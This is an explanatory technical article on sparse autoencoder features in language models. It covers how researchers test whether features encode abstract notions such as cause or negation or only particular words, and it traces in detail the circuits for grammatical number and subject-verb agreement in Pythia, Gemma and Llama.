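# Negation, causality, analogy, contrast, entailment, syntax and sentiment in sparse autoencoder features

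## Sparse autoencoders and the tests for an abstract feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity, which consists of thousands of numbers with no evident individual meaning, as a short list of active components, or features. People can often name a feature, such as Arabic script or legal citations, after reading the passages on which it is most active. Researchers have also described features for grammatical or logical notions such as past tense, negation and cause. These names are the hardest to trust because languages mark such notions with a handful of common words. A feature that tracks the word "not" and a feature that tracks negation will be active on nearly the same passages of ordinary text, so someone who reads only those passages cannot tell them apart.

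The difference matters when someone relies on the feature. A monitor meant to detect denials will miss "I refuse" and flag "not only did she agree, she paid" if its feature responds to the word "not" instead. The difference also bears on the older question of whether language models represent grammar and meaning as such, or only which words tend to occur together.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The vector's values at a given layer are the model's activations at that token. The vector has 4,096 entries in the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model studied in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

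Most of a model's individual units, or neurons, do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and have two explanations for it.

The better-known explanation is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model would benefit from representing far more properties of text than that. It can represent more if the directions overlap slightly, with each property spread over many neurons and each neuron responding to many properties. The overlap causes interference, but only a little if few properties are present at any one token. Korean text and web requests seldom occur together, for example, so one neuron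 can respond to both with little interference.

Bricken and colleagues also argue that training on next-token prediction can favour neurons with unrelated triggers without superposition, even when the model has no shortage of directions. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and there are four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model can predict the token with certainty in A but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7.

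### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If the meaningful units are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. An SAE does this by learning a large dictionary of them and describing each activation vector with only a few entries. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, with simplified letters, the encoder and decoder are:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

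Here x is the model's activation vector at one token. The encoder matrix E, with the offsets b and c, turns x into n feature activations f₁ to fₙ, and the function ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's activation by its decoder direction dᵢ and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. There are usually many more features than entries in x. For example, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on their 4,096-entry vectors.

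Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of the f values at zero. There are two common ways to enforce the second condition. One adds a price for activity to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained their SAEs this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). However, the penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those of features that belong in the description. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore preferred TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With TopK, the encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction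 error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda apply the limit across a batch of tokens in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), so one token may have more active features than another. Another variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every value below a learned threshold.

An invented example with a four-entry activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose the token is "because" in "He fell because it was icy", the offset b is zero, and x = (3.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.8). The encoder returns positive values for four features out of a dictionary of eight: 3, 2, 1 and 0.2. With K = 3, the last value becomes zero. The remaining three features have these directions:

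| Feature, as a person might name it | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "because" | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| start of a subordinate clause | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| talk of accidents | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The contributions add up to x̂ = (3, 1.2, 2.2, 0.8). Two entries have errors, 0.1 and −0.2, so the squared error is 0.05. With λ = 0.01, an L1 penalty on the three activations would add 0.06 to the loss, and the weak fourth feature would reduce the total loss only if it lowered the squared error by more than 0.002.

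Training does not use the names in the left-hand column. The SAE receives only activations, and its loss does not reward meaning. If a direction for the word "because" reconstructs the activations well, training will keep it, whether or not the model also represents causes. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the standard objective rewards details of wording and formatting along with content, and that all of these share the same small number of active features.

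Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent at high activations. No single neuron in the model responds to Arabic script nearly as specifically. At the same time, Cunningham and colleagues obtained features from the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. These features scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than neurons or the directions from older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

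### Lexical and abstract features

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature, which is a number that the SAE computes, from a concept, which is a quality of the text that a person can describe in words. A feature is interpretable when its values match the presence or absence of one concept. This definition doesn't restrict the sort of concept, so "contains the word 'because'" and "states a cause" both qualify.

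A *lexical feature* is one whose activation the presence of particular words or short phrases explains. An *abstract feature* follows a meaning or a grammatical category across different wordings, and stays silent when the usual words appear without it. The two definitions give the same prediction for the typical sentence and opposite predictions for the untypical ones:

| Sentence | Detector of "because" | Feature for cause |
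|---|---|---|
| He fell because it was icy. | on | on |
| It was icy; he fell. | off | on |
| She wrote the word "because" on the board. | on | off |
| She wrote her name on the board. | off | off |

Only the two middle rows help identify which kind of feature one has. Ordinary text contains many sentences like those in the first and last rows but few clean examples of the middle two, so a large corpus is not enough by itself to identify the kind of feature.

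Most language models read from left to right, so in "It was icy; he fell" no feature can respond to the causal link before the word "fell". In "He fell because it was icy", a feature may be active at "because", before the cause has appeared. Comparing activations at one fixed token could miss an abstract feature for causality, so researchers commonly take the feature's highest activation anywhere in the sentence.

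Many features fall between the purely lexical and the purely abstract. A feature that responds to "because", "since" and "due to" is not tied to one spelling, but a list of phrases still explains it, so this report counts it as lexical unless it also responds to causes stated without a connective. A lexical feature can also depend on context. Cunningham and colleagues found three separate features for the apostrophe, one for forms such as "don't" and "won't" and another for forms such as "I'll".

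Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted features that respond to one word and its variants. A feature qualified if, among the 20 tokens that activate it most, the highest activation exceeded the next by at least 30 percent of the highest value, and one complete word filled at least 60 percent of the places. Across the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, 364 of about 295,000 features qualified, 91 percent of them in the lowest layer. Loosening the thresholds and dropping the complete-word rule raised the count to 7,171, so any estimate of how common these features are depends heavily on the criteria.

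Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from a BatchTopK SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents, shared a stable concept, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. By this test, 17.2 percent of the features were high-level. The other 82.8 percent are not necessarily lexical, since a feature with no coherent pattern also fails. Topic features also pass, and a topic is easier to represent than a relation between two clauses.

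### Labels

There are four kinds of evidence that a feature is abstract, from weakest to strongest: a label written from its top examples, activation on minimal pairs, activation under paraphrase and translation, and intervention in the model. Intervention is the only evidence that the model uses the feature, but despite its rank, it is poor evidence of what the feature represents.

Labels are easy to produce, and most features have no other interpretation. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from 0.57, for a feature labelled mainly as the number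 5, down to −0.11, for the only feature with a label related to grammar, "actions performed by a subject or object".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a 2025 study of scoring methods, classes most bad labels as either too generic, covering more than the feature responds to, or too specific, covering less. An abstract name on a lexical feature is too generic, and common scoring methods penalize this error only lightly. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly even though it left out the negation, arguably the interesting part, because the score depended mostly on covering the active cases and hardly at all on excluding the inactive ones.

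*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which a feature for a single word is labelled as a grammatical category. GPT-5 had labelled a feature of Llama-3.1-8B as representing third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". A language model then wrote a sentence to fit the label, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it off, but the feature's activation was zero. The feature did activate on the word "Hates" in film titles, reaching 12.44. Because "hates" is a third-person singular verb, every top example fit the grammatical label, and none could have refuted it.

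*DECODE* (2026) points out that there is no set of correct labels to check such labels against. Typical dictionaries hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and researchers inspect around a hundred by hand, which is at most 0.6 percent of the total. A label is best treated as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Minimal pairs and their scores

Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic feature fairly precisely because Arabic script has a fixed set of characters that a simple program can recognise. They say they chose their showcase features partly for this reason. No such program exists for cause or contrast, so researchers usually use minimal pairs instead. Each pair contains a sentence with the property and an edited version that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible.

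Three scores summarise how a feature behaves on such pairs. They come from Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, who applied them to a wide range of linguistic properties with 50 pairs for each. First one sets a threshold above which the feature counts as "on"; Jing and colleagues took the feature's median activation. Then:

PS = P(on with the property, given off without it)

PN = P(off without the property, given on with it)

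FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often restoring the property turns the feature on, among pairs where the feature is off in the edited sentence. The probability of necessity (PN) is how often removing the property turns the feature off, among pairs where it is on in the original sentence. Feature representation confidence (FRC) is the harmonic mean of PS and PN, so it is low if either is low.

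Take an invented set of 50 pairs in which every original sentence states a cause:

| | Off in the edited sentence | On in the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **On in the original** | 35 | 5 |
| **Off in the original** | 10 | 0 |

The feature is off in 45 edited sentences and on in the originals of 35 of them, so PS = 35/45 = 0.78. It is on in 40 original sentences and off in the edited versions of 35 of them, so PN = 35/40 = 0.88. FRC, the harmonic mean of PS and PN, is 0.82.

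Suppose that all 50 originals contain "because" and that every edit removes it. Then exactly the same sentences have the causal property and contain the word, so a score of 0.82 can't show which of the two a feature detects. The table above would have the same counts for the word (35, 5, 10 and 0), and the word's FRC would also be 0.82. A perfect detector of "because" and a perfect cause feature would both score 1.00, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

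A different sort of pair can separate a word detector from a feature that tracks causality. Suppose the original 50 pairs are joined by 50 in which the cause has no connective, as in "It was icy; he fell", and the edit removes the causal link. The word detector is off in both sentences of every new pair, so its PS over all 100 pairs falls to 50/100 = 0.50, its PN stays at 1.00, and its FRC is 0.67. If the added pairs instead keep "because" in both sentences but only quote it in the edited one, the detector is on in both. Its PS then stays at 1.00, its PN falls to 0.50, and its FRC is again 0.67. A low PS therefore suggests that the feature misses the property when the usual word is absent, and a low PN suggests that it responds to the word when the property is absent. The pooled FRC hides this difference and might pass for moderate success, so separate scores for each kind of pair are far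 more informative.

Even with good pairs, the scores have two limitations. "Sufficiency" and "necessity" describe how the text affects the feature, and don't show how the feature affects the model's output. The on/off threshold also discards information about activation strength. If the threshold were below 1, a feature with an activation of 9 on "because" and 1 on an unmarked cause would count as on in both cases, despite its clear preference for the word. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested how much this kind of loss can matter on 80 synthetic features with known strong, middling and zero responses. Each feature had a correct description and a false one with the strong and middling cases swapped. On/off scoring rules and their close relatives preferred the correct description for at most 22 of the 80 features, while a rule that accounted for degree preferred it for all 80.

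### Paraphrase and translation

The stronger tests of meaning use examples that separate a word from the meaning it often signals. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with backtracking, the point in a chain of reasoning where one plan replaces another. A feature for backtracking should activate on a sentence about turning back from a blocked route, even if the sentence lacks the word "wait". It should not activate on a request to wait by the entrance, which contains the word but involves no change of plan.

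Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, define a genuine reasoning feature by three conditions. It must be reliably more active on reasoning than on other text, it must not respond to other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases such as "therefore", and it must stay stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and tone but keeps the logic. The same conditions can be applied to features for cause or negation. To test the second condition, they insert the tokens that activate a feature most strongly into unrelated text, a method known as token injection.

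Translation is a stronger test than paraphrase, because a Japanese sentence shares almost no tokens with its English original, though it often gets slightly too much credit. A feature that responds to "because", "weil" and "parce que" certainly detects more than spelling, which is a real finding about the model, but it may still only detect causal connectives in three languages. The test therefore also needs sentences that imply a cause without a connective, such as "It was icy; he fell", in German as much as in English.

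A failed paraphrase test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature stayed off at several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different feature for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. The model still represented the script there, but the SAE had split that representation between two features. So if a candidate feature for causality stays inactive on a paraphrase, this shows only that this feature is not the abstract one. Another feature, or a group of them, may cover the case, and studies of single features tend to leave that question open.

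### Ablation and steering

All the evidence so far concerns when a feature is active. A feature could track a property perfectly and have no influence on anything the model does. Interventions address this. To ablate a feature is to set its activation to zero, which amounts to subtracting its contribution:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

In the example with the token "because", ablating the subordinate-clause feature turns (3.1, 1.2, 2.0, 0.8) into (3.1, 0, 0.4, 0.8), and the rest of the model then runs on the altered vector. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αdᵢ, where a negative α pushes the other way. The researcher compares the model's output before and after the change, often using the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated one of their apostrophe features, the logit for "s", the token that usually follows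 an apostrophe in English, fell most. Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic feature and found that the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and judged the result consistent with their interpretation.

Passing an ablation test cannot show that a feature represents a meaning rather than a word. The single-token features studied by Cho and colleagues are as lexical as a feature can be, yet ablating one lowered the model's logit for its token in 178 of 208 conditions, where each condition is one layer of one model with one set of SAEs. This problem is greatest for the vocabulary of grammar and logic. Among features for function words, 38 percent shifted the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13 percent of features for ordinary nouns.

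Steering has the same weakness and is more misleading. Ma and colleagues note that strengthening a feature that detects "wait" can make a model produce "wait" more often, which makes the text look more reflective even though the feature doesn't represent reflection. Similarly, steering along a "because" direction may well produce more sentences with "because". A more informative experiment would be to steer the feature and count causal statements that contain no connective, or to ablate it and examine the model's predictions after a cause stated without a connective.

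Negative results also need care, because an ablation may have no effect even if the model uses the property. The cause may be the choice of SAE or redundancy in the model. Cho and colleagues compared families of SAEs that different teams had trained with different recipes. With Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs, the damage from an ablation tended to persist. With Llama Scope SAEs, the affected token returned to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98 percent of the time, as if other parts of the model had compensated.

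### Probes, dense directions and attribution patching

Three further techniques serve as comparisons or shortcuts in much of the research on linguistic features.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from activations. The common logistic form computes σ(w · x + a), where training sets the vector w and the number a, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also learn to rely on a word cue, just as a feature can. Probes are still a demanding baseline for SAEs. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation by Kantamneni and others on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. This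 is not very surprising, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information about the token than the vector it came from. Gao and colleagues used probes more narrowly, to measure whether an SAE had isolated a property at all. For each of 61 tasks, they fitted a separate probe to each feature and took the best feature's result as the measure.

A dense direction is a single vector that researchers find without an SAE, most simply by averaging the activations over sentences with a property, averaging them over sentences without it, and subtracting:

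v = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

Computing v requires researchers to choose a property in advance, whereas an SAE learns features without that choice. The advantage of v is that it combines all the differences between the two sets of sentences, including those an SAE would split across dozens of features. But it also includes unintended differences, so if only one set contains "because", v will include the direction for that word. Researchers can add v to the activations to steer the model, or remove it, as they would a feature's decoder direction.

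Attribution patching answers a practical problem. To learn which of 65,536 features matter for a given output, one could take each feature's value from another input and insert it. Cunningham and colleagues did this for sentences in which a model has to work out who receives an object, with one recipient's name replaced by another. For a chosen set of features, the patched activation is

x′ = x + Σ (f̄ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

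where f̄ᵢ is the feature's value on the other input. This is activation patching. It is exact, but every feature or set of features requires a fresh run of the model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. It takes the gradient, the rate at which the output would change for a very small change in the feature, and multiplies it by the whole difference f̄ᵢ − fᵢ. If the value would go from 0 to 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for all features at once. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate along the way, which becomes less safe as the difference grows, so the features at the top of the list still need a real patch or ablation to confirm them.

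## Grammatical number and subject-verb agreement

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In short sentences the subject is usually the noun just before the verb, so a language model could choose most verbs correctly by matching the last noun. This would fail on "the keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is singular but the verb is plural to agree with "keys". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet", which stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, an attractor, because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

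Agreement is easier to test than cause or contrast. Researchers can change the subject's number by changing one word, so good minimal pairs are easy to write. Natural sentences often contain an attractor, a noun near the verb that differs in number from the subject, which helps researchers test whether a feature tracks the subject's number or the nearby noun. The model's answer is also a single token, "is" or "are", so researchers can measure the effect of an intervention by the change in the difference between two logits.

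### Four things a plural feature might encode

A feature that is active in plural sentences might encode any of four things. It might respond to a word form, such as the ending "-s". It might respond to plural nouns, including those without the ending, such as "men". It might mark that the subject of the main clause is plural. Or it might push the model towards a plural verb as the next word. Four unfinished sentences tell these apart, if one looks at the last word, where the model has to predict the verb:

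| Text so far (correct next verb) | Ending "-s" | Plural noun | Plural main subject | Plural verb next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man near the cars (is) | on | on | off | off |
| The man near the men (is) | off | on | off | off |
| The men near the car (are) | off | off | on | on |
| The men that the dog (sees) | off | off | on | off |

In "The man near the cars", a feature for the plural ending "-s" and a feature for plural nouns should both be active at "cars", since it is a plural noun. A feature for plural main subjects should stay off throughout, because the subject, "man", is singular. A feature for plural verbs should be off when the model predicts "is". The model goes wrong only if the plural "cars" influences its choice of verb.

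A model may well contain all four kinds of feature. To choose the right verb in every row, it must at least register the subject's number, carry that information to the verb's position, and favour the matching form there. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) describes this as the minimal mechanism for agreement. Carrying the information is the hard part, because any number of words can come between the subject and its verb.

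### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, together with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits for agreement out of SAE features, and most later work on the topic reuses their sentences and their scores. There are four sentence templates, each of which yields pairs that differ in the number of one noun:

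| Template | Example | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |

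To find the circuit, Marks and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributes to the correct verb using integrated gradients, a refinement of attribution patching. The method averages the gradient at several points between the feature's two values and multiplies that average by the difference between the values. If a feature goes from 0 to 2 and the gradient shrinks steadily from 0.3 to 0.1, the estimate is 0.4. Plain attribution patching, which uses the gradient at only one point, would give 0.6. The features with the highest estimates form the circuit, and the same feature at two different tokens counts as two nodes.

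Two scores then measure the quality of the circuit. Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the same verb in the wrong number. One measures m for the full model, for the model with every candidate node replaced by its average value, for the model with only the circuit left intact, and for the model with only the circuit replaced:

faithfulness = (m(circuit intact) − m(all replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all replaced))

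completeness = (m(circuit replaced) − m(all replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all replaced))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything replaced, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit replaced, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. These values mean that the circuit alone preserves nearly all of the model's ability and that little of it remains when the circuit is replaced.

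Yao and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues obtained circuits with fewer than 250 nodes in both Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. These circuits use a tiny fraction of the available features, so a small part of each dictionary is enough to control the verb. But faithfulness is measured for the whole set of features, and a set could score well without containing any feature for plural subjects. On the simple template, for instance, features for plural nouns and features for plural verbs would be enough, because the only noun is the subject. Finding out what each feature encodes requires examining the circuit's features individually.

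### From plural noun to plural verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did this for Pythia-70M, a model with six layers and activation vectors of 512 entries. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and works on one token at a time. They trained SAEs on what each of these parts adds to the residual stream, instead of on the stream itself. They also trained SAEs on the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, and on the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. This let them follow number from the noun to the verb and see where each feature enters the stream.

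They measured the outcome over many verbs because a single pair can mislead. For example, a feature that raises "is" and lowers "has" may relate to tense rather than number. Their score combines 367 pairs of verb forms, using the log of the ratio of the singular form's probability to the plural form's. It gives more weight to verbs that are likely in the context and discounts interventions that change how likely the model is to produce a verb at all. For easy sentences, the score typically differs by 2 to 3 between singular and plural subjects.

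A feature first had to separate singular from plural sentences, with little overlap between its values in the two groups. Solinsky and Pakhomov then swapped the feature's value between the sentences of a pair and measured how far the verb score moved. Write B for the score, so that a higher B means a stronger tendency towards singular verbs. The strength of removing a plural feature is

strength = (B(plural sentence, feature set to its singular value) − B(plural sentence)) / (B(singular sentence) − B(plural sentence))

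If B is 2 for the singular sentence, −1 for the plural sentence and 0.8 after the swap, the strength is 1.8/3 = 0.6. A strength of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a strength of 1 means the model chose verbs as if the subject were singular. The strength of inserting the feature into the singular sentence is calculated the same way in reverse.

The chain starts in the embedding, where several features mark plural nouns, grouped by meaning. One is most active on words for people, with "men", "women" and "children" among its top words. Another responds most to inanimate objects such as lamps and tables, and a third to nouns about art, learning and religion. The irregular plurals show that these features do not detect the ending "-s". The first layer's MLP then adds broader plural-noun features.

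Neither the embedding nor that first MLP receives information from other tokens, so their features must have the same value at "cars" in "the cars are" as in "the man near the cars is", and the same value at "flies" in "the flies" as in "she flies". A list of words explains these features completely, so they are lexical by the definitions used here, even though the list mostly matches a grammatical category. Any abstract representation of number must appear later in the model.

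The subject's number reaches the verb by two routes. On the direct route, an attention head copies it to the last token before the verb, where features in the sixth layer promote plural verbs. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set the main plural-noun feature to its singular value in sentences with a relative clause, the leading plural-verb feature moved 75 percent of the way to its own singular value. The other route goes through the word after the subject, such as "that". Two competing features there, one for singular and one for plural, control a feature in the fifth layer that promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the subject and verb.

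This fifth-layer feature is the best candidate for an abstract number feature in Pythia-70M. Solinsky and Pakhomov followed it through sentences such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". When the main subject is plural, the feature is active at every token of the relative clause. Most of these tokens are not plural and many are not nouns, so no word at those positions could explain the activation. This matches the table's prediction above for a plural main subject. But the feature also promotes plural verbs, so "plural subject" and "plural verb next" are not fully separate in this model.

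At the end of the chain, the choice of verb depends mainly on a feature that promotes singular verbs unless a plural noun suppresses it. Other features promote plural verbs, but they matter less. One of them also promotes "sont" in French and "são" in Portuguese, so it is not specific to English.

### Misleading features and missing ones

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that neither minimal pairs nor interventions alone can show that a feature plays a role in subject-verb agreement. Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that change the verb when altered, so a researcher using only minimal pairs would have counted some that don't affect the verb. Intervention alone would have been just as misleading for one fifth-layer feature, which strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of sentences with a relative clause. In ordinary processing, its activation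 in these sentences followed the number of the noun inside the clause, so it played no part in agreement with the main subject. They concluded that a feature must pass both tests, meaning that its normal values should separate singular cases from plural ones and changing those values should change the verb.

Gradient estimates also missed important features. For sentences with the verb inside the relative clause, the 60 features with the highest gradient scores included only one of three plural-noun features, but all three had strong effects when Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped their values. In two larger models, the gradient filter failed completely on the embedding features, so the researchers had to test every feature individually. Published circuits based on gradient scores may therefore be missing features.

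The most important gap is that the features explain how this model represents number and where that information goes, but not how the model identifies the subject. For the number of "keys" to reach the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are", some attention head has to select "keys" rather than "cabinet". A head does this by matching a query vector at the later token against a key vector at each earlier one. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature in these vectors that marks a noun as the subject. They trained an SAE on the query and key vectors of the head that carries most of the number information, and ablated its 1,024 features one at a time. The link from plural noun to plural verb weakened by more than half for 11.04 percent of the features, compared with 11.62 percent of random directions, so the SAE did no better than chance.

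### Why attractors cause errors

The same circuit explains some of the model's mistakes. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular. But the feature for plural main subjects stays active throughout the relative clause, so it is still somewhat active at "minister" and makes a plural verb more likely. Removing it from the last token made singular verbs more likely in such sentences and eliminated much of the interference from "lawyers". There is less interference in "The lawyer that the ministers", which fits the finding that this route promotes plural verbs more strongly than singular ones.

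These errors are good evidence that the model tracks number by grammatical structure. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would always choose the correct verb form after "The lawyers that the minister", since "minister" is both the nearest noun and the subject of the next verb. The mistake can occur only if the model still represents the number of the main subject while it processes the clause.

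### Agreement circuits made of neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to be useful as parts of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier studies should have compared SAE features with neuron activations rather than with the entries of the MLP's output vector. An MLP computes its activations by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then mixes them into an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Each entry of that vector combines many neurons, and nothing in the architecture makes it likely to represent anything in particular.

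Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with the four templates of Marks and colleagues, using 300 pairs per template to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They closed the remaining gap with a different attribution method, relevance patching. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where every nonlinear step is fixed at its behaviour on the current input. Relevance patching needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their integrated gradients, and gives less noisy scores. With it, about 200 neurons reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

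The comparison did not put the SAEs at a disadvantage, since an SAE circuit could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node. The result also held when Arora and colleagues searched for the circuit without the edited sentences. However, they compared only the size of the circuits, not whether people can understand their parts. They concede that the neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

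Yao and colleagues reduced the number much further in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer relative of Pythia-70M. Their main sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors", with singular and plural nouns balanced in both positions. They found 21 candidate neurons using relevance patching, a second search method and some selection by hand, then dropped the three whose removal made the least difference. The final circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in the fourteenth layer, and eight neurons in the last two layers at the position where the model predicts the verb.

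Yao and colleagues describe the circuit's effect with two percentages, necessity and sufficiency. These measure effects on the model's output, whereas the scores of the same names in *LinguaLens* measure how the text affects a feature. Both percentages are based on the agreement gap, which is the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The average gap was 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced it to 0.76, so necessity was 78 percent. Inserting the activations from the sentence with the opposite subject moved the gap to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the swap achieved 83 percent of the full effect, which is the sufficiency. Swapping everything along the same path, which involves about 6,000 times as many neurons, achieved 88 percent.

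The circuit worked well on sentences that Yao and colleagues had not used to build it. Sufficiency was 80 to 89 percent across relative clauses, 82 percent on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia articles, 82 percent with new subject nouns and 85 percent with new verbs, which a list of memorised word pairs could not have achieved. But when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42 percent and the swap no longer made the model favour the other verb form. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight late neurons work only directly after a noun phrase and that others take over after an adverb. If they are right, the part of the circuit that produces the verb works only in a narrow context, while the part that registers the subject's number may be general.

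The circuit has much in common with the chain in Pythia-70M, although the two groups used different methods. In Pythia-1B too, the first-layer MLP seems to construct the noun's number. Yao and colleagues had to leave this MLP out of their circuit because replacing it with an average harmed the model's predictions in general. The fourteenth-layer head reads mainly from the subject but also from the preposition after it, which has roughly half the effect. This resembles the indirect route in Pythia-70M, which stops at the word after the subject.

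### The privative account of number

A language model could represent number with a binary system, in which singular and plural each have their own mark, or with a privative system, in which only the plural has a mark and the model treats a noun without it as singular. Linguists have long described the singular as the unmarked number in human languages, and Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that language models also use a privative system.

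Part of their evidence is that in three of their four sets of sentences, every number feature found at the subject in Pythia-70M was more active on plural nouns. Features more active on singular nouns appeared only in the set with long relative clauses. They then trained SAEs on the embeddings of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested all their features (16,384 and 32,768 respectively). Every feature with a sizeable effect on the verb was again a plural feature, with one exception in Llama that applied only to verbs inside a relative clause.

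The other part is an asymmetry in strength. The table gives the strength of removing and of inserting the most influential embedding feature in each model:

| Model | Across a prepositional phrase (remove / insert) | Across a relative clause (remove / insert) | Inside a relative clause (remove / insert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
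| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Plural features predominate in Pythia, Gemma and Llama. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark from a plural noun has a much larger effect than adding it to a singular one, but in Llama the reverse is true. For Gemma and Llama, the evidence covers only the embedding, before the model has processed any context.

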